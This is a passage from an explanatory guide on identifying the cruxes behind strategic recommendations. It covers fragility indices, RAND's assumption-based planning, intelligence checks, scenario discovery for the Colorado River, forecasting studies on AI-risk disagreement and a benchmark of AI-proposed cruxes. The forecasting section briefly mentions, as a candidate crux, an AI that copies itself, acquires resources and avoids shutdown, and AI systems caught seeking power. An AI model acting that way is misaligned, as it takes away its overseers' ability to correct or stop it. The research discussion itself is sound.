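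The chance of a flip can mislead when used alone, because some flips hardly matter. Suppose instead that k is 1.2 with probability 0.4 and about 0.87 otherwise. The chance of a flip doubles to 40%, but if the flip happened, waiting would be worth only 1.008, barely better than spending now. Learning k would be worth about $32,000, less than a tenth as much as before. Health economists face the same problem when they report how likely a treatment is to be good value for money. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (2015) warns that this probability alone can "dramatically overstate decision sensitivity".

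Even a likely and important flip may not be worth investigating if nobody can get the answer in time. The foundation would benefit most from knowing whether its money will arrive too late. If it knew this today, it would wait in the 60% of cases where the money arrives in time and spend now in the rest. That knowledge would be worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per dollar, or $2.4 million, almost seven times the value of learning k. But the foundation may have to wait most of the five years to find out.

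In the engineering example, knowing the heaviest load that the protection system will ever face would be worth the most, at €1.88 million. That is about twice the value of knowing exactly everything that the engineer could in principle learn. Straub and colleagues leave this load out of their ranking because it is random and no amount of study would reveal it. *CruxBench* likewise gives a score of zero to any question that nobody can resolve, and it requires each question to resolve within a 30-day window.

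The foundation can instead look for evidence that will be available sooner, such as the outcome of talks about a pause. If the decision is due in March and the talks end in December, the outcome can help only if the foundation postpones the decision, which is worthwhile only if knowing the outcome would help more than the delay would hurt. A report should still name a crux that nobody can resolve in time, because readers need it to judge how confident to be in the conclusion.

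### Threshold measures in medicine and economics

In *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) defined a clinical trial's fragility index as the smallest number of patients who would need a different outcome for the result to lose statistical significance. By convention, a result is significant if a difference at least as large would arise less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect.

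They illustrate the fragility index with two imaginary trials of drugs to prevent heart attacks. In the small trial, 1 of 100 patients on the drug has a heart attack, compared with 9 of 100 on a placebo. In the large trial, 200 of 4,000 patients on the drug have one, compared with 250 of 4,000 on a placebo. Both results have a P-value of 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 2% of the time. One more heart attack among the patients on the drug would raise the P-value in the small trial to 0.06, so its fragility index is 1. One more in the large trial would barely change the P-value.

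Walsh and colleagues calculated the index for 399 trials in leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials scored 3 or less. Low values are also common in more specialised fields. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery* reports a median of 3 across 18 studies of the index in orthopaedic subspecialties.

Whether such numbers are worrying depends on how easily those patients' outcomes could have been different. Walsh and colleagues found that, among the 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients they had lost track of, 53% had lost more patients than their fragility index. In those trials, the missing outcomes might have changed the conclusion, but only if enough of them had gone against it.

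Economists have a related measure based on removing data. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) look for the smallest share of a dataset whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Testing every possible set is usually impractical. Even with 400 data points, there are over a billion ways to remove four, and testing them all at one second each would take more than 33 years. They instead estimate how much the result would change if each point counted slightly less, then remove the most influential points and rerun the analysis to check.

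In a study of small loans in Mexico, a single observation out of about 16,500 determined whether the loans appeared to raise or lower average household profit. Other results were much sturdier. For example, reversing one estimate of how cash payments affected poor Mexican households required removing 697 observations, or 6.6% of the data.

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but the share of data that must be removed to reverse it depends on how large the effect is compared with the variation between individuals. If the effect is relatively small, that share can be small however large the sample is. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding such results, but suggest being more careful about applying them to a somewhat different population. That precaution is sensible for strategic researchers who borrow evidence from other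 times and places.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to old votes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by having people compare the answers of two models. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which version of GPT-4 came first. In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, a smaller test with carefully chosen questions and expert judges, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

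All these measures are based on the easiest way to overturn a result, which may be an unusual one. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, therefore propose a version of the fragility index for typical patients. It is the smallest group size at which, for more than half of all possible groups of patients, changing outcomes within the group could overturn the result. Another version allows only changes in outcome that are reasonably likely.

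They tried these measures on data from 1,629 smokers, in which those who quit were significantly more likely to die over the following years. The ordinary fragility index was 6, and all six patients came from the 6% of the sample who had quit and died. The version for typical patients was 21, which is probably the better guide to how easily the result could have gone the other way.

Both numbers concern changes in patients' outcomes, but a conclusion can survive one kind of change and not another. In data from a randomised job-training experiment, Dang and colleagues could remove the evidence of a benefit by setting the earnings of three highly paid trainees to zero, but none of the 16 analyses they considered removed it. In the smoking study, the link between quitting and death was no longer significant when Alexander and colleagues took account of how many years each person had smoked.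 The original comparison had left out this important variable, and counting patients could not have revealed the omission.

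## Methods for finding cruxes

Analysts can calculate a threshold only for a factor they have already thought of, so they first need a way to list the factors. Military planners, intelligence analysts and water engineers have developed methods for this, usually without using the word "crux". Few of these methods have had a controlled test.

### Working backwards

The cheapest method needs one person and perhaps half an hour.

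1. Name at least one realistic alternative to the recommendation.
2. Assume that the alternative is in fact better.
3. Write down everything that could explain this.
4. Take each explanation separately and ask whether learning that it was true would be enough to change the recommendation. If so, it is a crux.
5. Try the remaining explanations in pairs, to catch joint flips.

Planners tend to defend their plan when asked whether it could be wrong, but telling them to assume that it *is* wrong gives them a puzzle to solve. In the psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem", which uses the same approach, a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why.

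Suppose the staff of the foundation with $10 million assume that waiting is better than spending now and try to explain why. Three explanations come from their formula: growth is higher than they thought, the money is less likely to come too late, or later opportunities are better. Someone may also think of the other donor. A fifth explanation is that the organisations they fund can't hire fast enough to use $10 million this year. If the second $5 million would do only half as much good as the first, spending everything now is worth $7.5 million, less than the $8.4 million from waiting (assuming the organisations will have grown by then). Hiring capacity is therefore another omitted crux. With that limit, spending half now and investing the rest, which the foundation never considered, would be worth 5 + 4.2 = $9.2 million, more than either alternative.

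Staff should look for reasons the advice was wrong, rather than reasons it turned out badly. "The later money would have arrived in time" is a weak answer, because the foundation already gives this a 60% chance, and spending now is still its best choice. "We misread the evidence about how much time we had" is better, because staff can check that evidence before they spend anything.

The weakness is that people can write down only what they can imagine. Someone who shares all of the author's background beliefs will probably produce much the same list.

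### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, developed a more systematic method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when many of the army's plans assumed conditions that were disappearing. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps. Planners identify the important assumptions in an existing plan, then work out which of these could fail within the period the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts (warning signs that it is failing), shaping actions to influence whether it holds, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

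An assumption is important in this sense if the plan would change significantly were it false, which is very close to the definition of a crux. The army expected to fight alongside other nations' forces, but Dewar and colleagues didn't count this assumption as important, because the army would operate the same way alone. They did count the assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective, because much of the plan depended on it. In a later book with the same title, Dewar (2002) replaced "important" with "load-bearing", which is harder to misread.

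Dewar's simplest example is a plan for dinner with a "special someone" at a seafood restaurant. The planner probably hasn't thought about whether the guest likes seafood, although the evening depends on it. The planner has noticed other assumptions, such as being able to sit on the patio and having a working car. The weather forecast is a signpost for whether the patio will be usable, reserving the table is a shaping action, and asking about borrowing a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action.

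Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for sentences in which the plan commits to a real choice, then asking what would have to be true for that choice to be right. "We will stress offensive operations" is a useful sentence because an army could reasonably do the opposite. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is much less useful because hardly any army would choose the opposite. Pressing for a national AI law before an international treaty is also a real choice, and a report that recommends it is probably relying on two assumptions, that the law could pass sooner and that companies wouldn't move abroad.

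When RAND applied the method to the army's plans for the next 25 to 30 years, the researchers and the plan's authors agreed on a list of 23 assumptions. Fifteen appeared explicitly in the plan's documents, and the other eight were implicit. Dewar and colleagues give nine examples from the list and remark that only the implicit ones among them are arguably important. If this is typical, readers who check only the stated assumptions will miss many of the ones that matter.

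To find out which assumptions were vulnerable, RAND asked 16 defence analysts and army officers to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the army's job now was. RAND wanted the questions rather than the guesses, because the questions showed which changes the experts considered possible. One question was whether the United Nations had become able to enforce its sanctions militarily. The researchers matched such changes to the assumptions they would break, then studied four of the pairs more closely.

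The same exercise for the foundation's plan to spend now might produce this table:

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other donor is about to pay for the same projects | Yes | Yes | Another funder announces grants in the same area |
| Grantees can use all the money this year | Yes | Yes | Grantees still have many unfilled posts |
| The chance of being too late is above 28.6% | Yes | Yes | The leading AI countries agree to a long pause on training |
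| Investments will grow by less than a factor of 1.67 | Yes | Not within the advisers' range | Returns run well above 11% a year |
| Grantees will publish in academic journals | No | Yes | None needed |

The foundation should watch the first three. A reader who takes tenfold returns seriously would add the fourth.

Planners can easily remove items from such a list too early. Dewar and colleagues advise them to keep unlikely failures on it for as long as they can, noting that the disappearance of the military threat in Europe once looked like a good candidate for removal. They admit that nobody can know when the list is complete, but expect it to grow each time an organisation repeats the exercise. This helps an army that plans every few years more than it helps the author of a single report. Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions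 we could think of", because a newcomer may notice something the planners thought too obvious to write down.

The evidence that the method works comes mostly from its developers. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, his team told a manufacturing company's head of planning, who was taken aback, that the company's plans seemed to assume a permanent boom. The market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. Such stories show that outsiders can find assumptions that planners had overlooked, but not whether RAND's five steps find more of them than an hour with a well-informed critic would.

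### Checks from intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts use a shorter version of the same idea, the key assumptions check. They write down their current conclusion and list every premise, stated or not, that must be true for it to hold. They ask why they believe each premise and what would make it false, and keep only those the conclusion depends on. During the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, DC, for example, many people pictured a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were two Black men in a dark blue car. Listing "one man", "white" and "van" as separate premises would have made it easier to ask what evidence there was for each, though a bad premise is always easier to spot afterwards.

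Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, devised a longer, eight-step procedure for choosing between explanations, which he describes in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Analysts list the possible hypotheses and the evidence, then mark in a matrix whether each item of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. An item that fits every hypothesis equally well can't help analysts choose between them. Analysts tentatively favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The sixth step is the most useful for finding cruxes, because analysts ask which few items the conclusion depends on and what would follow if those items were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.

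Suppose analysts want to know whether a large new building abroad is a secret AI training site or an ordinary data centre. They consider the two equally likely at first, and have three items of evidence:

- The owner has bought many chips, which is equally likely either way.
- The building uses a lot of electricity, which is 1.5 times as likely if the site is secret.
- An informant says that the site is secret, which is four times as likely if it is.

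Heuer's matrix doesn't require numbers, but they make its sixth step easier to follow. The odds of a secret site are 1 × 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, or about 86%. Without the informant, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If the analysts would warn their government only above 75%, the informant's reliability is a crux and the chip purchases don't affect the decision.

The example also shows two ways to go wrong. If the electricity figure came from the same informant, an unreliable informant would invalidate both items and put the analysts back at 50%. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, object that working through a matrix item by item discourages analysts from noticing such connections. The analysts could also start from the wrong probability. If only one in ten buildings of this kind had ever turned out to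 be secret, the same evidence would give odds of 6 to 9, or 40%. The matrix has no row for that base rate unless someone adds one.

Tests of the whole procedure have been discouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a probability problem to analysts who had just been trained in the procedure and to untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was marginally less accurate, and its probabilities were less consistent with one another, but its members were somewhat better at judging how useful each piece of information was. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied the written work of 50 analysts from the same experiment. The trained analysts skipped some steps and were less likely than the untrained ones to use the relevant base rates.

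Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. The method again did not improve coherence. They also cite 2019 work by Whitesmith in which the method reduced neither confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

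These results are a good reason not to choose a conclusion by Heuer's method, even though the US and British governments have recommended it in handbooks for analysts. They are much weaker evidence about the sixth step, because the experiments scored people's probabilities and not their lists of critical evidence. The better score for judging usefulness is mildly encouraging. A strategic researcher could reach a conclusion another way, with proper attention to base rates, and then use the sixth step to find what it depends on.

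### Searching a model for the conditions of failure

When analysts have a computer model of the problem, they can use it to help search for cruxes. Robust Decision Making, another method from RAND, is for problems where experts disagree about how likely different futures are. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. One of its tools is scenario discovery, which Groves and Lempert (2007) applied to California's water supply in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*. Analysts run a plan through the model under many combinations of inputs and mark each run as a success or a failure. They then use an algorithm to search for a simple description of the failed runs.

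The foundation's formula is small enough to do this by hand. If growth is 1.2, 1.4 or 1.6, the chance of being too late is 25%, 32.5% or 40%, and the quality of later opportunities is 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, there are 27 combinations. Spending now is the worse choice in 10 of them.

| Description of the failures | Combinations that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is 1.6 | 9 | 5 | 50% | 56% |
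| Later opportunities are at 1.2 | 9 | 7 | 70% | 78% |
| Later opportunities are at 1.2 and growth is at least 1.4 | 6 | 6 | 60% | 100% |

Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description. Density is the failure rate among combinations that fit the description. Adding a second condition usually raises density and lowers coverage, and Lempert (2020) lists interpretability as a third criterion to weigh against both. With these ranges, the quality of later opportunities describes the failures best, and the last row shows a combination that would be easy to miss if factors were tested one at a time.

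A much larger application concerns the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The rules for operating its two main reservoirs expire in 2026, and the US Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains how the agency compared possible replacements. The title's initials stand for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty, the family of methods to which Robust Decision Making belongs. For one goal, keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet, the analysis went as follows:

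1. Analysts combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with 3 starting levels for the reservoirs, which gave 1,200 futures.
2. They simulated each plan in every future from January 2027 to December 2060. A plan succeeded only if the lake stayed above 3,500 feet in every month.
3. They described each future by 15 statistics, such as the driest single year and the average flow in the worst 10-year drought.
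4. For each statistic, an algorithm found the value at which about 90% of the futures it predicted to be successes really were successes.
5. They kept the statistic that best predicted failure on average across all the plans.

Under one plan, called Supply Driven, the lake would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river had a 10-year drought with an average flow below 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The average was 11.8 in the worst such drought on record, from 2012 to 2021, so the plan will probably fail unless the future is wetter than the recent past.

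Analysts used to report such results as the percentage of simulations that failed. *Looking Beyond Risk* (Prairie, 2021) found that Lake Powell dropped below 3,490 feet, the minimum for generating power, in 30 of 332 simulated flow sequences. That is about 9%, but the figure would have been different if analysts had included more dry sequences. Prairie also looked for what the 30 had in common, and found that failure was likely if flow averaged 11.4 million acre-feet or less from 2021 to 2026. The average for 2017 to 2021 was 11.5 million. People who disagree about the climate can all use that comparison, but the 9% is useful only to those who accept the mix of sequences behind it.

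The search still covers only what analysts put into it. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the 400 sequences came from recent records, climate models and reconstructions of ancient droughts. Analysts removed 996 very wet sequences from one set of 5,600 because they doubted such high flows, but kept very wet sequences from another set of climate projections. Examining different levels of upstream water demand required a separate study, the Bureau's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026).

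The analysts also tested one statistic at a time to keep the results easy to read, although the algorithm can handle several at once. They could therefore have missed failures that occur only when two conditions are combined. Users might have accepted more complicated results, since people in the experiments reported in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) preferred more accurate descriptions.

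An algorithm can also identify false cruxes. Lempert (2016) presents a study of a proposal to get 25% of US energy from renewable sources by 2025. Analysts ran 882 simulations and searched for what the most expensive tenth had in common. The resulting description used four factors, but one of them, the cost of producing biofuel, was weak enough that a standard significance test would have rejected it. With fewer simulations, the algorithm is likely to include more factors by chance.

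Knowing the conditions under which a plan would fail doesn't settle what to do about them. When the Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) appeared in July, the seven states that share the Colorado River had been negotiating for four years and still hadn't agreed on long-term rules. The agency proposed a flexible 10-year framework instead of rules for about 20 years. Under every plan, someone has to weigh deeper cuts in water deliveries against emptier reservoirs, and the states can disagree about that even if they accept every number.

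Few strategic questions about AI have a model as good as the one for the Colorado River. Researchers can still run the search on a rough formula, as in the foundation example, but the search can't find a factor that the formula leaves out, such as the other donor. So it makes sense to work backwards or list assumptions first, and to search a model afterwards.

### Asking people who disagree

An opponent has usually thought of things that the author hasn't, and has no reason to leave them out. A simple procedure is to ask each person for their conclusion and what would change it, before they hear one another's answers, and then compare the lists. Factors on which they give different answers may explain the disagreement. A factor that appears on only one list may be a crux that everyone else missed.

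The most ambitious published map of this kind is "Crucial questions for longtermists", by Convergence Analysis. (Longtermists give high priority to improving the long-term future.) A question could qualify in any of three ways:

- Longtermists disagree about the answer, and the disagreement affects their strategies.
- Some of them think that learning more about it would change their strategies.
- Some of them seem not to have noticed it, and noticing it might influence what they do.

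The collection then breaks large questions into smaller ones. For example, the topic of when to work and donate includes the question of how people's leverage over the future will change, which in turn includes how neglected longtermist causes will be and when windows of opportunity might close. The foundation could use this branch as a checklist. Its formula covers investment growth, but its analysis leaves out two other questions in the collection, namely how likely someone is to expropriate the investments and whether the people who eventually spend the money would act in ways that today's donors would endorse.

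Convergence Analysis deliberately excludes from its list questions on which all longtermists agree, takes longtermism as given and mostly sets moral questions aside. That keeps the list manageable, but a belief that everyone in the group shares could still be wrong, which could overturn all of their strategies at once. Someone outside the group would be more likely to question it. Convergence Analysis also doesn't estimate how much any answer would change anyone's plans. It leaves gathering data on what people believe, and building models into which readers could put their own answers, for later work.

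The Unjournal's record of stated cruxes starts from individual writers instead. It is a searchable table of about 39 forum posts and, where possible, adds a related question that academic research might answer. The table is part of the organisation's Pivotal Questions project, which looks for research questions that matter to decisions. It took only one to two hours to make with help from AI. The Unjournal warns that coverage is patchy and tilted towards AI safety, AI welfare and choosing between causes, so the number of entries on a topic doesn't show how many cruxes the topic has.

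Such a table is an easy way to find candidate cruxes, but it depends on people knowing and admitting what would change their minds. As Lewis suspected, many stated cruxes may only be strong considerations. A reader can check by asking the writer what they would do if the crux turned out to be false. If they would do much the same thing, it isn't a crux. Forecasters have tried more formal approaches, such as drawing trees of conditional questions and comparing many AI-generated answers.

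### Writing a crux down

A crux like "whether there will still be time to spend the money later" is hard to use, because two people could look at the same events and disagree about whether it had been resolved. The Colorado River analysts avoided this by giving each goal four parts: something to measure, a threshold, a preferred direction and a frequency. For Lake Powell, the goal is for the monthly water level to be above 3,500 feet in every month. People often forget the frequency. A single month below 3,500 feet in 34 years would fail this goal, but it wouldn't fail a goal that only required 90% of months to be above that level.

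Dewar and colleagues had the same problem with the army's assumption that the US would remain the world's policeman. A UN force stepping into a conflict would be some evidence against it, but they thought even three interventions in the next four conflicts would be ambiguous. Planners have to decide in advance how many would be enough. Dewar and colleagues also want signposts to be genuine, and compare a faked one to a bank robber's unloaded gun. A government could sign an agreement to pause AI training and carry on in secret, so inspectors' reports would be better evidence of a pause than its signature.

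A good sign may also appear well before the event. In the 1980s, the oil company Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, which would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. Cheap Soviet gas could flood the market if relations with Europe improved. According to Peter Schwartz, as retold by Dewar and colleagues, Shell's planners asked who might lead such a change, and their candidates included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. This success story was selected in hindsight, and other companies presumably watched for people who never came to power. But the sign was specific enough that any newspaper reader could have spotted it.

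The foundation could write its crux about timing like this: "By 31 December 2027, will the US and Chinese governments both have signed a published agreement that bans training runs above a fixed amount of computation for at least two years, and will inspectors have reported that both are complying?" If the governments have signed by the deadline but the inspectors haven't yet reported, the answer is no. The foundation should also record how each answer would affect the advice. A yes would lower the chance of being too late to about 20%, and the foundation should then invest whatever it hasn't yet spent. A no would raise the chance to about 42%, and it should keep spending.

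## How well people and AI models identify cruxes

Nobody has a complete list of the true cruxes behind any strategic recommendation, so researchers can't directly mark a proposed list right or wrong. Four recent studies use indirect measures instead. Two asked forecasters how much each answer would change their minds, a third looked at how far a betting market moved, and the fourth checked whether a model's forecasts differed on the point. All four concern forecasts rather than recommendations, and they define a "crux" as a question whose answer would change a probability. This is looser than the strict definition, because the new probability may leave the best option unchanged.

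### Why two camps disagree about AI risk

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's view. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter.

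Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) report two such studies in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis*. Neither side moved much, but both named cruxes that they expected to change their views. An earlier working paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes an eight-week study in April and May 2023. Its 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had suggested some of them.

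The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls. On the calls, each person summarised the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

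| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in the concerned group had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

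Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. Every two weeks the staff turned about 11 of the most promising into precise questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these 33 questions, and about an hour on each of the four that looked best. They estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and what they would then think about the risk of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how much each person expected to learn from the answer, and how much closer together it would bring a sceptic and a concerned participant.

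One of the best cruxes was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk but would take a demonstration seriously. Concerned participants would become somewhat less worried if AI progressed for years without one. For the median pair, learning the answer would shrink the gap between them by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

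There is a mathematical limit on how much a single question can be expected to narrow a disagreement. Averaged over the possible answers, weighted by how likely a person thinks each one is, their forecast after learning the answer must equal their forecast today. Suppose a concerned participant is at 25% and would move to 40% after a yes or 20% after a no. A sceptic is at 1% and would move to 3.4% or 0.2%. Both think that a yes is 25% likely. The gap between them is 24 points today and would be 36.6 after a yes or 19.8 after a no, which gives a weighted average of 24. Both would learn something, but they have no reason to expect to end up closer together.

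The expected gap can shrink only if the two sides disagree about how likely the answer is. Suppose the sceptic thinks a yes is only 5% likely, and would change their forecast to 10.5% after a yes or 0.5% after a no. The gap would be 29.5 points after a yes and 19.5 after a no. If the true chance of a yes is 15%, halfway between the two sides' estimates, the expected gap is 21 points. A good double crux is a question of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a single question could be expected to close much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

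Individuals did somewhat better at finding questions that would inform them personally. At least half of the participants in each group had a question worth 5–10% as much as being told whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. A yes to the question would lower that estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Although a yes would change the estimate a lot, the participant thinks it is only 20% likely, so the question removes only about 5% of the uncertainty by the entropy measure.

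The two groups' best questions were mostly different. The concerned group's questions tended to be about alignment, or whether researchers could make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Some popular topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were weak cruxes for both groups. One strong crux for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. This is an extreme case of an evidential crux, since the change of mind alone wouldn't reveal what they had learned.

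Most of the disagreement was about matters that nobody can settle by 2030. Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

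Some of this agreement comes from counting more outcomes, including very low human wellbeing, but the longer period seems to matter more. When both groups considered the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, their estimates were still 1% and 32%.

The participants also started with different worldviews. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants gave more weight to the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. Such assumptions are hard to test with a forecasting question.

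The exact figures are unreliable because each side had only 11 people, who were chosen for their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute also didn't ask how the cruxes were related, so several answers together might close much more than 5% of the gap, or hardly more if they all tended to come out the same way. And participants were only predicting how they would change their minds, and won't find out whether they were right until 2030.

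Scholars in other fields have reported changing their beliefs more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Clark and Tetlock, 2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 people who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported some updating of beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said that it was complicated. Participants in these collaborations usually design a study to test rival predictions, so they often had new data to respond to, while the people arguing about AI risk mostly had each other's arguments.

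### Getting better questions from experts

The same institute had already been testing a more structured way to find cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change this estimate. The method is named for its branching structure, in which one event can depend on an earlier one. For example, a person might name a breakthrough in AI and then say what they would watch for if it happened.

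The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, judged how likely each event was and how much either answer would change their views. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

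The table lists the top three questions of each type. Each score is a question's value as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems deprive many people in a country of basic freedoms, such as voting or access to their money? | Interviews | 3.55% |
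| How much revenue will deep learning bring in? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will efforts to align superintelligent AI succeed? | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Who will win a long-running bet about a machine passing the Turing test? | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Will scientists emulate a human brain on a computer? | Platforms | 0.23% |

The ninefold advantage is over questions from forecasting platforms, which weren't trying to find cruxes. People follow a question there because it interests them, and the platforms mainly want accurate forecasts. So the study shows that asking experts for informative questions works better than borrowing popular ones, but not that long interviews work better than, say, asking the same experts to email their three best ideas.

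A question can score well because it is so close to the outcome, as the top question is. Anyone who learned that AI had killed huge numbers of people would become more worried about extinction, but by then it would be very late to act on the information.

The judges' own views also matter, because these judges were relatively sceptical of AI risk and mostly preferred questions about concrete harms, while the experts also valued questions about alignment. McCaslin and colleagues are cautious about this difference because the samples were so small, but it fits what the two camps said in the adversarial collaboration. A strategic researcher who asks only one camp will probably get a list of questions whose answers wouldn't change the other camp's views.

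The method also takes a lot of time and work. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and most of the effort went into interviews, question wording and forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shortening the interviews, taking only one or two questions from each, and using AI models for some of the work.

### Cruxes proposed by AI models

AI models can propose thousands of cruxes cheaply, but someone still has to find out whether they are any good. CruxBench, which Dai and colleagues released in September 2026, uses prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The price of a bet that pays $1 if an event happens is a rough estimate of its probability. The test works as follows:

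1. Dai and colleagues take a yes-or-no question whose outcome is already known and choose a period of up to 30 days while betting was still open.
2. They give a model up to ten news articles from before that period and ask for one crux that will resolve during it. The model can't search the web.
3. Another model looks up the answer to the crux and when it became public.
4. They compare the average price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after, and convert the change into bits.

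Eight models were tested on 293 questions. Because bits are hard to picture, the last column of the table shows the equivalent change in a probability that starts at 50%.

| Model or comparison | Average score (bits) | Equivalent change |
|---|---|---|
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 50% to 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 50% to 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 50% to 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 50% to 57% |
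| Five other models | 0.009 to 0.012 | 50% to 56% |
| Random moment | 0.007 | 50% to 55% |

Prices move all the time, so even a crux that resolved at a random moment would get some credit. Only the top three models scored significantly higher than random timing would, and two of them might not pass a stricter test that corrected for comparing eight models at once. The hindsight score is the largest price movement in each period. No model could be expected to reach it, because many of those movements were surprises or noise.

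More capable models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.90 between these scores and a general index of capability. Their cruxes were also generally more useful to other forecasters. When Dai and colleagues told three other models how Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes had turned out, those models' average squared forecasting error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, even though its score was nearly as high. Many of them were about announcements or stated intentions, which can move a market without revealing much about what will happen.

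The wording of a crux made a large difference to its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, one question was whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed asking whether a suspect would be arrested *and charged*. On 25 October the authorities announced two arrests, and the market probability that jewels would be returned rose from about 24% to 43%. Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's scored only 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days later, when the market had already reacted to the arrests.

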